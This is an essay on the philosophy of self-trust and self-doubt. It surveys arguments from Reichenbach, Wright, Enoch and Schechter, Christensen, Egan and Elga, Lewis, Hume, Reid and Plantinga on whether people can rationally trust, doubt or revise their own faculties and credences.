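Even if people may trust some methods without evidence, something has to explain why they may trust those methods and not others. Enoch and Schechter's main example in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* is inference to the best explanation, in which a person accepts the hypothesis that would best account for what they have observed. This method is basic, in that people use it to support other methods and have nothing more fundamental to support it with. Starting instead from wishful thinking, or from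 inference to the third worst explanation, would be unreasonable, and that can hardly be a brute fact.

They develop an idea from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who imagined a blind man lost in the mountains. The man feels a trail with his stick. It might lead him over a precipice, but if there is any way out, it lies along the trail, so he is reasonable to follow it. Enoch and Schechter apply this to belief:

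1. A rational person ought to pursue certain projects, such as explaining the world around them, deciding what to do and planning ahead.
2. If a project can succeed only if a certain method works, a person must either use the method or abandon the project.
3. Nobody can rationally abandon a project that they ought to pursue.
4. People can succeed in explaining the world by inferring to the best explanation, and they could not succeed if that method did not work.
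5. So they are justified in using it, unless something turns up to count against it, even if they have no prior reason to think it reliable.

Reichenbach wanted to defend one particular rule for predicting the future from the past, but critics showed that his reasoning supported infinitely many rival rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter think their own account can allow close rivals. On their view, a person is justified in using a method only if they need it and could succeed with it. If a slightly different standard of "best" explanation would also bring success, people would be justified in using either. Choosing the third worst explanation is not justified, because nobody could explain the world that way. Members of an imaginary community who always expect regularities to break down are not justified either. They may have no other way of making predictions, but they cannot succeed with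 this one.

### Whether needing a faculty makes it reliable

Critics of all these arguments can object that needing something does not make it work. Fricker imagines a person who is fleeing a predator and comes to a ravine with only a rickety bridge across it. They should run across, but their need does nothing to strengthen the planks. People with poor eyesight and a bad memory likewise need their eyes and memory as much as anyone does. Probability theory gives the same answer. Write R for "my faculties are reliable" and N for "I cannot do without them". Then

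P(R | N) / P(not-R | N) = [P(R) / P(not-R)] × [P(N | R) / P(N | not-R)]

If people would need their faculties just as much whether or not those faculties were reliable, the last fraction is 1, and learning N does not change the odds of R.

Enoch and Schechter say they have shown more than that basic methods are useful. They agree that a belief can be useful without being justified, as when someone pays a person to hold it. They also consider a villain who threatens to distort a person's perception of the world unless that person adopts some silly method. The person would have a good practical reason to adopt the method, but it would not be basic, because the person would have inferred from the threat that they should use it. The method also would not be what enabled the person to explain the world, since any success would come from the villain leaving their perception alone.

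They add that their account is a theory of why certain methods are justified, and that people can use those methods without knowing the theory. This explains how a child can be justified in believing what she sees. It helps less with an adult who wonders whether to trust their own faculties. The account requires that people can succeed by using those faculties, and the adult would have to use them to find out whether people can.

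Wright faces the same difficulty. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several ways of showing that entitlement makes acceptance epistemically rational and concludes that none succeeds. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, one that never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better. Crusoe's choice fits this description if poison is no worse than starvation, but belief fits it less well. If a person's faculties are unreliable, trusting them will produce many false beliefs, and someone who cares a great deal about avoiding error may think that worse than having no beliefs. Wright's statement of the argument includes the condition that failure should be no worse than not trying. The condition is easy to accept in practical life, because a person without beliefs could not find food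 or cross a road. But then the case for trust rests on practical needs, which do not bear on whether one's beliefs are true.

Foley and Wright largely concede the point. Foley says there are no guarantees of accuracy, and Wright describes his own approach as "damage limitation". But they deny that trust is rational only when there is evidence for it. They have a good case, because people have to rely on something and no one could have evidence for everything they rely on. This supports relying on one's faculties, but it doesn't show how good those faculties are.

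### Examining a mind with itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks people can investigate that further question and need not call any of this faith. He starts his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) by asking why he believes that the Sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but he then needs a reason to think the future will be like the past. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, but its past successes do not show that it will work tomorrow. People often conclude from such questions that science too rests on unjustified assumptions.

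Yudkowsky answers that he can examine Occam's razor and his own brain as he would anything else. He has to use his brain to do this, but using it does not exempt it from examination. How brains evolved, for instance, gives him particular reasons for doubt, since natural selection did not shape them to do mathematics. It also gives him a reason for some confidence, since natural selection would have eliminated creatures that learned exactly the wrong lessons from experience.

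This partly answers the objection about reliability. People can get evidence about how good their minds are from what they find when they use them, though not from the fact that they must use them. Wright says that people may take some things for granted, whereas Yudkowsky would keep everything open to question, though never everything at once from a neutral position.

However, a mind that reasons badly could also approve of its own reasoning. Yudkowsky himself imagines beings who expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening. When asked why they reason in a way that has always failed, they reply that it has never worked before, so they expect it to work now. Yudkowsky thinks people can tell acceptable loops of justification from ordinary circular reasoning, but he leaves the distinction mostly to common sense.

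Enoch and Schechter propose that an argument that uses a method to defend that same method can have value only if people are justified in using the method without first having reason to think it reliable. By this criterion, someone may argue that inference to the best explanation is reliable because the success of science would otherwise be a mystery, even though this argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. An astrologer cannot defend astrology with a horoscope, because nobody is justified in relying on horoscopes to begin with. The criterion gives sensible results, but only for those who already accept Enoch and Schechter's account of which methods people may start from.

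### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Foley and Zagzebski both argue that people who trust themselves must, to be consistent, also trust others. Foley holds that another person's belief is by itself a reason to believe the same thing, unless there is evidence against the belief or the person. He argues that people get most of their opinions from those around them, especially in childhood, and that human beings everywhere have broadly similar intellectual equipment. He concludes that if a person's own opinions are trustworthy, the opinions of people with the same background and equipment must be trustworthy too.

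Zagzebski accepts the conclusion but doubts the argument from shared background. Even if someone got 90% of their beliefs from a group, the group might have passed on mainly its true beliefs and kept its many false ones to itself. She relies instead on the similarity of human faculties. A person who uses their faculties soon discovers that others have the same ones, and has no reason to think their own more reliable overall. Someone who still relied only on their own would miss a vast number of truths, and would be valuing their faculties because they were their own and more than the truth.

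Fricker has a different objection to each of two versions of the argument. The first version starts from a person's belief that their own faculties are reliable. Fricker agrees that this person should believe the same of anyone who resembles them in whatever makes them reliable, but she denies that being human is enough. People are reliable about such things as whether there is a table in front of them, but they seldom need to be told these things. On the matters they do ask about, such as what happened at a meeting or which laptop is the best value, reliability depends on training, experience and care, which vary from person to person. A shared upbringing would perhaps justify trusting one's former schoolmates, but not a stranger.

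Suppose that a person has no opinion about how reliable their faculties are and relies on them only because they must. Foley might say that they should treat like cases alike and rely on other people's faculties too. Fricker answers that someone who crossed a rickety bridge to escape a predator is not inconsistent if they refuse to cross similar bridges when nothing is chasing them. Similarly, the person has to rely on their own faculties but can decline to believe a stranger.

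The bridge example is a good reply to anyone who bases self-trust on necessity alone. It does not work against Zagzebski, because in her sense people who trust themselves also assume they are reliable. Fricker has to rely on the point about training and care against her, and that point leaves much of Zagzebski's argument intact. For example, a passer-by who says it is raining has eyes as good as one's own, so it would be odd to trust one's own eyes about rain and not theirs.

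Fricker thinks people may be drawn to the stronger conclusion by a sense that they owe others the respect of believing them, rather than by consistency. She rejects this as a ground for belief because a reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true. One can instead show respect by listening carefully and being willing to reconsider.

### How much self-trust licenses

None of these arguments vindicates any particular opinion. A person with a thousand beliefs, 95% of them true, would be right to trust their faculties in general, but that trust would not help them identify the fifty false beliefs. Two people with equally good grounds for trusting themselves can also hold contradictory opinions, at least one of which must be wrong. Foley welcomes some of this disagreement. He wants to leave room for people who rationally reject the most cherished opinions of their time, so he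 cannot also hold that self-trust supports one side of every dispute.

The arguments give even less support to unusual methods. Wright considers a man who tries to pick winning horses by rolling a pair of dice for each runner. His project presupposes that the dice are some guide to the results. But he is not entitled to trust them, because he could easily collect evidence against them by methods with better standing, such as comparing the rolls with the results. Enoch and Schechter restrict their account to basic methods for a similar reason. An investor's hunches about share prices are not basic, so they have to be justified by more basic methods, such as memory and arithmetic applied to the investor's past results.

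Wright's two conditions also explain what changes when someone reminds the tired doctor how long she has been awake. Until then she has no particular reason to doubt that she is thinking clearly, and she is entitled to presuppose it. Afterwards she has such a reason, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because a rested colleague, whose judgment is more secure than hers, can check the diagnosis. She can no longer trust her diagnosis without further justification, but she can still trust her hearing when the colleague answers.

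Foley and Zagzebski also hold that further evidence can overturn trust in a faculty, and Enoch and Schechter call the justification they describe prima facie. When the evidence concerns one faculty or one night's work, a person can turn to other faculties or other people. If it concerned their judgment as a whole, they would have to use that judgment to assess the evidence.

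## Whether one can coherently believe that one's own judgment is unreliable

It is easy to believe that someone else has bad judgment. In Egan and Elga's *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), a geologist, Professor X, studies the track record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z's opinions about geology are highly inaccurate. She then finds out that she is Professor Z. The record hasn't changed, but she can't just add "my opinions about geology are mostly false" to her other beliefs and leave those opinions as they are. Philosophers trying to work out what would go wrong if she did usually ask whether her beliefs would be coherent, meaning that her credences would obey the laws of probability.

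### Anti-experts

The philosopher Roy Sorensen described the extreme case. An anti-expert about a claim p believes p exactly when p is false. In other words:

Either she believes p and p is false, or she does not believe p and p is true.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines how someone might become an anti-expert, a person whose beliefs about some subject are reliably wrong. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if their brains are not in it. She has watched many trials and is sure that the device works. Then someone puts it on her head and switches it on. If she believes that her brain is in that state, she has reason to think it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, she has reason to think it is.

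Sorensen argued that a consistent person who knows what she believes cannot believe that she is an anti-expert. Suppose she believes p and knows that she does. She can be an anti-expert only if p is false or she doesn't believe p, and each of these contradicts something she believes. Now suppose she doesn't believe p, and knows this. Then she can be an anti-expert only if p is true. If she concludes that p is true, she believes p and contradicts herself as before. If she doesn't, she is refusing to believe something that follows directly from what she accepts.

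Anti-experts may still exist. The device might work perfectly on the neurologist, and her colleagues could consistently believe that it did. Her position resembles G. E. Moore's paradox. A person cannot sensibly assert "It's raining, but I believe that it isn't," even though it may well be true of them.

Milder doubts lead to the same trouble. Suppose that someone is more than 99% confident of a claim q, and knows this. She also wants to be modest, so she gives a probability of more than 5% to being badly wrong, which would mean being over 99% confident of q when it is false, or under 1% confident when it is true. Then:

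1. She is certain that her confidence is over 99%, so she can be badly wrong only if q is false.
2. She therefore gives more than 5% to q's being false, which leaves less than 95% for q.
3. But she gives more than 99% to q.

Being unsure of her own opinions hardly helps, because few people are unsure enough for it to matter. She thinks the chance that q is false is under 1%. To reach a 5% chance that she is wrong about q, she would have to give over 4% to the possibility that she is almost sure q is false, when in fact she is almost sure it is true.

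The contradiction arises because she tries to add more doubt to the doubt that her confidence already expresses. A person who is 90% confident has already given 10% to being wrong. Someone with a hundred opinions, each held at 99%, can coherently expect one of them to be false. But there is a limit to how bad a person can think her own opinions are. Egan and Elga measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a person's credences and the truth, with true claims counting as 1 and false ones as 0. If she is coherent and knows that her credence in a claim is x, the squared error she expects is

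x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

A person's expected Brier score, calculated from her own probabilities, is never more than 1/4, which is the score of someone who answers "50%" to every question. Lower scores mean greater accuracy, so she cannot expect her opinions on a subject to be less accurate than having no opinion at all.

### The self-respect principle

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, examines a principle that connects a person's credence with her view of that credence:

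P(q | P(q) = x) = x

One principle of epistemic self-trust requires that a person's credence in q, given that her credence in q is x, be x. This is stronger than the tautology that whoever has credence x has credence x, because it forbids her to regard her own present credence as too high or too low. She may regard other credences that way, including her own future ones. If she expects to take a drug tomorrow that will convince her she can fly, she has no reason to give that future conviction any weight now. Several philosophers have called the principle for present credences uncontroversial or even undeniable.

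The doctor who has been awake for 36 hours seems to be a clear exception. Suppose that her credence in an embolism is 0.9, and that she thinks diagnoses she makes in this state, with this much confidence, are right only 70% of the time. Then

P(embolism | P(embolism) = 0.9) = 0.7

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a claim but considers her judgment unreliable, so that her credence in the claim, given that she has credence 0.9 in it, is only 0.7. It would seem reckless of her not to make this allowance. But if she is certain that her credence is 0.9, taking that fact as given tells her nothing new, so her credence given that fact must also be 0.9, which contradicts the 0.7.

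Being slightly unsure of her credence would not make her coherent, as another of Christensen's examples shows. Someone planning a walk around London has a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny, but suspects he is too optimistic. He is 90% sure that his credence is 0.8, and given that it is, he thinks sun is only 0.6 likely. These two estimates commit him to a credence in sun of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The 10% chance that his credence is something else can add at most 0.1, so his actual credence of 0.8 is above the coherent maximum of 0.64.

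Christensen nevertheless argues that the principle has exceptions. Far more people believe they are the Messiah than can be right. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him he may, without realizing it, have a credence of one in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. Even given that he does, he should put the chance at less than one in a million, because millions of other people would have the same credence. This violates the principle but seems entirely reasonable. Christensen can coherently violate it because he doubts that he has the credence he would disapprove of. He also argues that even an ideally rational person should not be absolutely certain what her credences are, since people can be mistaken about them. He concludes that the principle applies to a person only to the extent that she is confident, and correct, about her own credence.

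The doctor knows fairly well how confident she is, so this exception doesn't help her. But Christensen thinks the principle has little to do with respecting oneself. If his wife's credences about the weather happened to be close to his own, and he knew what they were, he could not coherently think hers much too high either. If he did, he would be ignoring something he took as a sign of how likely sun was. On this reading, the doctor has no obligation to trust her diagnosis, but she cannot count her tiredness against it and remain as confident as before.

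### Revising a belief without a reason

Egan and Elga accept that conclusion. They hold that when Professor X learns whose record she has been reading, she should change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert, rather than go on believing that she is one. How she should change them depends on what she has learned. Egan and Elga distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. A thermometer that gives random readings is useless, but one that always reads high on cold days and low on hot ones is informative to anyone who knows about the fault.

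In a milder case, a teacher's memory is getting worse. He would once have been 99% sure that a certain student was called Sarah, but he allows for his memory and is now 90% sure. Then he overhears someone call her Kate. Suppose this is ten times as likely if her name is not Sarah as if it is. His confidence should fall to about 47%. If he had ignored his worsening memory, it would have fallen only to about 91%. The teacher is coherent throughout, and his doubt about his memory shows up as a lower credence about the student's name.

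Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt, objects that this takes for granted what needs explaining, which is why the teacher went from 99% to 90%. Presumably he thought that his memory was unreliable. But Roush argues that if he thinks this only of his past self, he has no reason to change what he believes now, and if he thinks it of his present self, he is incoherent. She concludes that he has three options, all bad. He can call himself unreliable and revise, which gives him a reason but makes him incoherent. He can revise without calling himself unreliable, but then he has no reason to revise. Or he can ignore the evidence about his memory.

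Roush is right that coherence alone does not explain the revision. But a belief about the past can be a reason to revise, because people's present confidence often rests on judgments they made earlier. The doctor can treat "I diagnosed an embolism after 36 hours without sleep" as a fact like any other, and ask how likely an embolism is given that fact. If the answer is 0.7, she has a reason to lower her credence to 0.7. She never has to hold a credence of 0.9 while knowing that she holds it and thinking it too high. Roush's own solution, a rule for adjusting confidence to estimated reliability, also treats people's judgments much like instrument readings. The drawback is that the doctor has to at least partly set aside her own interpretation of the symptoms and tests, which may have been correct.

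Other philosophers think that evidence of incompetence can be so overwhelming that a person should believe she is an anti-expert, even if this makes her incoherent. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can be more rational for believing this of themselves. He may well be right, since nobody is fully coherent and the belief might lead someone to be more careful. But the belief would still be incoherent, because it breaks the laws of probability.

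### Deferring to an ideally rational judge

The doctor can also compare her credence with someone else's. Write R(q) for the credence that a maximally rational person would have in q if they were in her situation, with only her evidence. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, considers the principle that she should defer to this person:

P(q | R(q) = x) = x

When the doctor learns how long she has been awake, she concludes that a maximally rational person in her position would have a credence of 0.7, and she adopts it. That conclusion gives her the reason Roush demands. Because it concerns R, not her own credence P, she can know what her own credence is without contradiction. She also revises in the standard way, by adopting the credence she already thought appropriate given what she has now learned.

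Deference also allows for some lasting doubt. In an example of Christensen's, Ava has a credence of 0.7 that the next US president will be a Democrat. Her evidence is messy, and she strongly doubts that it supports exactly 0.7. If she thinks the rational credence is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, she can keep her own, because the two average to 0.7. Brayden, a staunch Republican, also starts at 0.7, but then learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of things he would dislike, so he has to lower his credence. A person can therefore coherently think that her credence is probably wrong, as long as she doesn't expect it to be wrong in one direction.

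The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the doctor could coherently have a credence of 0.9 while believing that the rational one is 0.7, since P and R are different. The laws of probability allow this, but if she also accepts the deference principle and is certain that the rational credence is 0.7, she can't coherently stay at 0.9.

A difficulty arises because a maximally rational person may not know that they are maximally rational. Even a pilot who was reasoning flawlessly would have to take the altimeter seriously and admit that hypoxia might be affecting them. To see why this matters, let R′ be a complete set of credences that might be the ideal one, and apply the deference principle to it:

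P(q | R′ is ideal) = R′(q)

Now let q be the claim that R′ is ideal. The left side is then 1, because R′ is certain to be ideal given that R′ is ideal. So R′ must also assign 1 to q, which means that only someone certain of being ideally rational could be ideally rational. Such certainty would be a serious fault in the pilot.

Christensen found a similar problem with an unmarked clock. Chloe is looking at its minute hand, which is at 21 minutes past the hour, and she can't quite distinguish this from the positions next to it. Suppose the rational credences for her are 0.3 for 21 minutes, 0.2 each for 20 and 22, and smaller amounts for positions further away. Someone then gives her a trustworthy chart of the credences that would be rational for her at each position of the hand. She learns from the chart that 0.3 is the rational credence in "21 minutes" only if the hand is at 21. So given that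 0.3 is rational, she can be certain that the hand is at 21, but the deference principle allows her a credence of only 0.3.

Elga's solution is to defer to what the ideal person would think if they too learned that they were ideal:

P(q | R′ is ideal) = R′(q | R′ is ideal)

Under the revised principle, both sides equal 1 in Chloe's case, and the ideal pilot can remain unsure of being ideal. According to the encyclopedia, the principle has problems of its own. It also cannot identify the ideal person, so the doctor still has to estimate, while tired, how confident someone thinking perfectly would be in her diagnosis.

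### Methods that recommend themselves

Similar questions arise about whole methods of forming beliefs. David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) defines an inductive method as a systematic way of letting evidence determine one's degrees of belief. A person can use such a method to estimate almost anything, including how accurate various inductive methods are. Lewis says that a method recommends whichever method is most accurate by its own estimates, and he calls a method immodest if it recommends itself. He compares choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that all rank consumer magazines. A shopper cannot use the rankings to choose a magazine without first deciding which magazine's rankings to trust.

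Lewis admits that immodesty doesn't prove a method is good, since a crystal-gazer's method can also come out best by its own estimates. But he argues that a method must be immodest to be adequate. If a person trusts a method and wants to be accurate, but finds by using it that a rival is more accurate, she should switch to the rival, so she could never settle on the first method.

Lewis tested this requirement on a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn of red and white balls, and eight are red. To predict the next ball, they add some number λ of imaginary balls to the sample, half of each colour. If λ is 2, the probability of red is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. A larger λ makes the method more cautious. Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample.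 But when all the balls drawn so far have the same colour, that method is the one with λ = 0, which makes a person who has drawn one red ball certain that any other ball is red too. Lewis kept the requirement and blamed the measure of accuracy. A critic soon proved that if the measure ignores possibilities that the evidence has already ruled out, every method in the family is immodest, so the requirement doesn't help anyone choose between them.

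Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, goes further and argues that methods which recommend a rival are incoherent. He imagines that *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow the advice of another magazine, *Smart Shopper*, instead of its own. *Smart Shopper* advises them to buy only toaster Y, so nobody can follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, quotes the general form of the argument. Suppose method M prescribes belief state X for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow. M also prescribes switching to method N after seeing lightning, and N prescribes a different state, Y, for the same experience. So M prescribes both X and Y. Elga concludes that a fundamental method, one that isn't subject to any further method, can never coherently rank a rival above itself.

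A method can meet this requirement and still allow a great deal of self-correction. The doctor's method might include a rule that she accept a rested colleague's diagnosis whenever she has been awake for more than 24 hours. When she defers to the colleague, she is following her own method. Its advice would conflict only if it also required her to keep her own diagnosis in those cases.

### A dispute over how to settle disputes

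Elga's test is harder for some rules about disagreement to pass. Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Feldman and Warfield explain in *Disagreement* (2010) that some think peers who disagree should split the difference. On this view, if two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45, each should become about equally confident in the two answers. But peers also disagree about whether to split the difference, as Brian Weatherson pointed out, so people who follow the rule must become less confident in the rule itself.

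In Christensen's example, Connie is 99% confident that peers who disagree should split the difference, and Steadman, her peer, is equally confident that they should stick to their own assessment of the evidence. After a long discussion they still disagree, so Connie follows her rule and lowers her confidence in it to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that Steadman's rule is correct, in which case she should have stayed at 99%. She compromises between 50% and 99% and arrives at about 75%. Her own rule now seems more likely than Steadman's, so she goes down to about 62%, and so on.

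Matt Weiner showed that there is a point at which she can stop. Suppose for simplicity that Connie and Steadman each started out certain, and let c be Connie's credence in her rule. If her rule is right, c should be 1/2, and if Steadman's is right, it should be 1. Weighting these by how likely she thinks each rule is gives

c = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 1

so c = 2/3. Christensen finds this solution odd, because the more probable Connie thinks her rule is, the more weight she gives to the lower figure. He traces the oddity to the assumption that she should mix the recommendations of different rules in proportion to her confidence in them. The rule of splitting the difference doesn't include that assumption.

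Elga thinks that the rule of giving ground when others disagree is incoherent unless people restrict it. He argues that once Connie is less confident of the rule, she should give less ground in her next dispute, for instance over a restaurant bill, but the rule still requires her to give as much ground as before. He therefore proposes that people give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

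Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, replies that the rule's requirements don't conflict. It requires Connie to stop believing in the rule and to compromise in other disputes, and she can do both. People can act as utilitarians would recommend without having any opinion about utilitarianism. The requirements conflict only if we add the principle that people should change their methods as their confidence in those methods changes. Elga relies on this plausible principle, but someone who splits the difference doesn't have to accept it.

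Littlejohn seems right about this, although Connie would then be revising her beliefs by a rule that she thinks may well be wrong. She avoids this under Elga's restriction, which exempts the rule from itself. He argues that the exemption isn't arbitrary, because nobody can sincerely recommend something and also say that a contrary recommendation is better. But Steadman could exempt his own rule on the same grounds. If Elga is right, Connie and Steadman must each hold firm on their basic rule for forming beliefs, which doesn't help anyone decide between the two rules.

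### Doubting one judgment at a time

People can still doubt a particular judgment and then revise it. Suppose that the doctor has lowered her credence in an embolism to 0.7 and asks a rested colleague, who diagnoses an embolism in 90% of the patients who have one and 10% of those who don't. If the colleague says it is an embolism, and has reached this view independently, her credence should rise to

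(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

This is higher than her original 0.9 and much better supported. She can coherently think throughout that she was in an unreliable state when she diagnosed the patient.

Doubts about one's own logic and arithmetic are harder to hold coherently. In Christensen's example, a volunteer is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and is sure it follows that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles almost invariably wrong, though they feel quite normal. He would be foolish to stay as confident as he was. But his answer does follow, and the laws of probability require complete confidence in whatever follows logically from what one is certain of. So he can respond sensibly to the warning only by becoming incoherent. Christensen accepts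 that even a perfect reasoner who received misleading evidence of this kind would have to fall short of some ideal.

The volunteer can at least respond, because he has no reason to think the drug affects his ability to understand a warning. Some philosophers argue that a doubt that also covered that ability would refute itself.

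## Whether total doubt of one's own judgment refutes itself

A person who learns that a drug may have spoiled their logic can fall back on the rest of their mind. Someone who doubts all of their judgment has nothing to fall back on, and the doubt extends to the reasoning that produced it. Opponents of scepticism have often concluded that such a doubt refutes itself. Their charge runs as follows:

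1. A person who doubts all of their judgment has some reason for doing so, such as a long record of mistakes.
2. They have to use their judgment to recognize the mistakes and to see why these are a reason for doubt.
3. If none of their judgment deserves trust, then this part of it doesn't either.
4. So if the doubt is correct, the person has no good reason for it.

If the charge of self-refutation succeeds, it removes the support for total doubt but leaves open whether the doubt is correct, so "refutes" is too strong a word. Someone who says "I can't speak" shows that the sentence is false, but someone who concludes that their judgment is bad doesn't show that it is good, because they could have hopeless judgment and have reached this truth by luck. Similarly, an anti-expert can exist even though she cannot consistently believe that she is one.

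### Hume's answer

David Hume, Reid's contemporary and main opponent, had already presented the charge of self-refutation as a dilemma in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). If the sceptic's arguments are strong, reason must have some force, since the arguments are themselves reasoning. If they are weak, they cannot overturn anything. Hume was defending an argument in which each check on one's judgment adds a new doubt until no belief is left, but anyone who uses reason to argue against reason can use his answer to the dilemma.

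He pictures reason as a monarch who is at first secure on the throne. The sceptic is the monarch's enemy but has to shelter under the monarch's protection, because he has only rational arguments to fight with. His arguments are like a patent, a document under the royal seal, that declares the monarch unfit to rule. The patent carries as much authority as the monarch has at that moment. As it takes effect, it weakens the monarch's authority and therefore its own, until both have vanished.

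On Hume's account, the sceptic's arguments are strong when a person starts to follow them and weak once they have undermined that person's trust in reason, so nobody has to call them simply strong or simply weak. Critics hope that the arguments will collapse and leave reason intact. Hume replies that the arguments lose force only as fast as reason does, so they could not destroy themselves without first destroying all conviction. He thinks nature protects people's beliefs by making them judge, just as it makes them breathe. He doubts that anyone has ever sincerely and constantly been a total sceptic.

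Hume asserts without argument that the two sides start out equally strong and weaken each other equally. This seems wrong for many beliefs. A person may be much surer that two and two make four than of any premise about the weakness of human reason. If such premises imply that she should doubt the sum, she can reasonably reject one of them instead. Hume's answer shows that a sceptical argument could reduce trust in reason while relying on it, but not that it would eliminate that trust.

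### Assuming what one means to reject

The sceptic might also compare himself with a mathematician who gives a proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest whole number, she assumes that there is one, adds 1 to it, gets a larger number, and rejects the assumption. She uses the assumption without believing it. The sceptic can say that he likewise borrows everyone else's assumption that reason is trustworthy, argues from it to the conclusion that reason isn't trustworthy, and rejects the assumption.

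This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses the sceptic of secretly trusting reason, but the comparison with the mathematician fails at the last step. She gives up one assumption and keeps the rules of inference she used to refute it, so she is left with a result. The sceptic's assumption covers those rules too. Once he gives it up, he can no longer infer that reason is untrustworthy, or even that the assumption caused the trouble.

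He can still leave his opponents with a problem. If his argument is sound by their standards, then following those standards carefully gives them reason to doubt the standards. To solve this, they have to find a mistake in the argument. Pointing out that he has no conclusion of his own is not enough, because the problem is in their position.

### Reid's reply

In *Reasoning*, one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2006), Reid sets out to find the mistake. He first ridicules the attempt to prove by reasoning that reason has no force, comparing it to claiming to see clearly that oneself and everyone else are blind.

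The comparison works against someone who claims to have proved the point, but less well against someone who is only worried about it. Suppose a woman seems to read a letter in which an eye clinic tells her that she has gone blind and is hallucinating everything she seems to see. If she is really reading a letter, the letter is wrong. She would be foolish to find this reassuring, because a blind person who was hallucinating could hallucinate such a letter.

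Reid's other points are more careful. He notes that Hume begins by calling the rules of the demonstrative sciences, such as mathematics, "certain and infallible". People discovered those rules with fallible faculties, so Hume treats some human judgments as infallible to show that all are fallible. Reid also finds an ambiguity in Hume's talk of error in our estimate of our faculties. It might mean that people misuse sound faculties, for instance when they are hurried or upset, or have something to gain from the answer. In that case they should calmly review the evidence, which may well confirm their first judgment. Or it might mean that the faculties are deceptive even when people use them properly.

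Deceptive faculties would be a reason for global doubt. On this possibility, Reid says that every judgment takes the trustworthiness of judgment for granted, including any judgment about how trustworthy judgment is. If a sceptic seriously suspends his trust until he has proof, nobody can reason him out of his doubt. He will have to wait for new faculties to judge the old ones. His first doubt already stops all his judging, so he doesn't need an endless series of doubts.

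Reid also concedes that no reasoning can prove our faculties trustworthy, and says that a sceptic who claims only this "stands on firm ground". *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on Hume's section, points out that Reid in the end agrees with Hume that reason cannot defend itself. Reid asks only that the sceptic live accordingly, and remarks that one who keeps away from the fire like everyone else is probably pretending to doubt. But keeping away from the fire shows at most that the sceptic believes it is dangerous. It doesn't show that he has good reason to believe this, and Hume had already admitted that people cannot help having such beliefs.

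### Plantinga's loop

Reid also thought it arbitrary to distrust the senses until reason has approved them, since the two faculties "came both out of the same shop". The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga quotes the remark with approval in *Sin and Knowledge*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), but he thinks Hume had a better reason for scepticism. Hume believed that nobody could know how the world or human beings originated. Plantinga argues that someone who has no idea how their faculties arose, or what they are for, also has no idea how likely those faculties are to be reliable.

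He compares this person to a space traveller who steps onto an unknown planet and finds something like a radio. It produces English sentences about matters she cannot check, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. At first she believes them. Then she realizes that she doesn't know who made the device or why, or whether it has any purpose. She should now stop believing the sentences, though she has no reason to think them false.

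The traveller can still trust her own mind while she thinks about the radio. A person in the same position about their own faculties has no such refuge. Their reasoning then seems to go round in a loop:

1. The person concludes that they cannot tell how likely it is that their faculties are reliable, and stops believing that they are.
2. All of their beliefs came from those faculties, so they have reason to withhold every one of them, including the conclusion they have just drawn.
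3. Once they withhold that conclusion, they have nothing left against their faculties, and they trust them again.
4. With their trust restored, they go over the argument, find it as convincing as before, and return to step 1.

Plantinga calls the reason for doubt a "self-defeating defeater", but he denies that the person gets past step 2. They withheld the conclusion only because they doubted all their faculties, and that doubt is still a reason not to trust those faculties. He thinks a rational person would end up agnostic about their faculties, the world and their own doubts, which is how Hume described the true sceptic. Plantinga holds that this agnosticism would be rationally required even if the person could not live that way.

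Philosophers who treat self-trust as a default can disagree. On Wright's view, for instance, people may presuppose that their faculties work unless they have sufficient reason to think otherwise. Someone who has suspended judgment about every reason for doubt no longer accepts any of them, so they seem free to trust their faculties again. In that case step 3 is correct, and the person never reaches a stable position.

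Plantinga is right that this would be a strange way to regain trust. The person drops the argument only because they distrust their faculties, so once they trust them again, they no longer have a reason for having dropped it. But the agnosticism he ends with is strange too. The agnostic could not say why they don't trust their faculties, because they have withheld belief in that reason along with everything else. They would be doing what reason requires without being able to believe that reason requires it.

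One could try to prevent the loop by appealing to our strong natural conviction that our faculties are sound. Plantinga, following Reid, replies that this conviction comes from those same faculties, so it cannot settle a doubt about all of them. This is a good reply once someone has the doubt, but it doesn't show that they should have started doubting.

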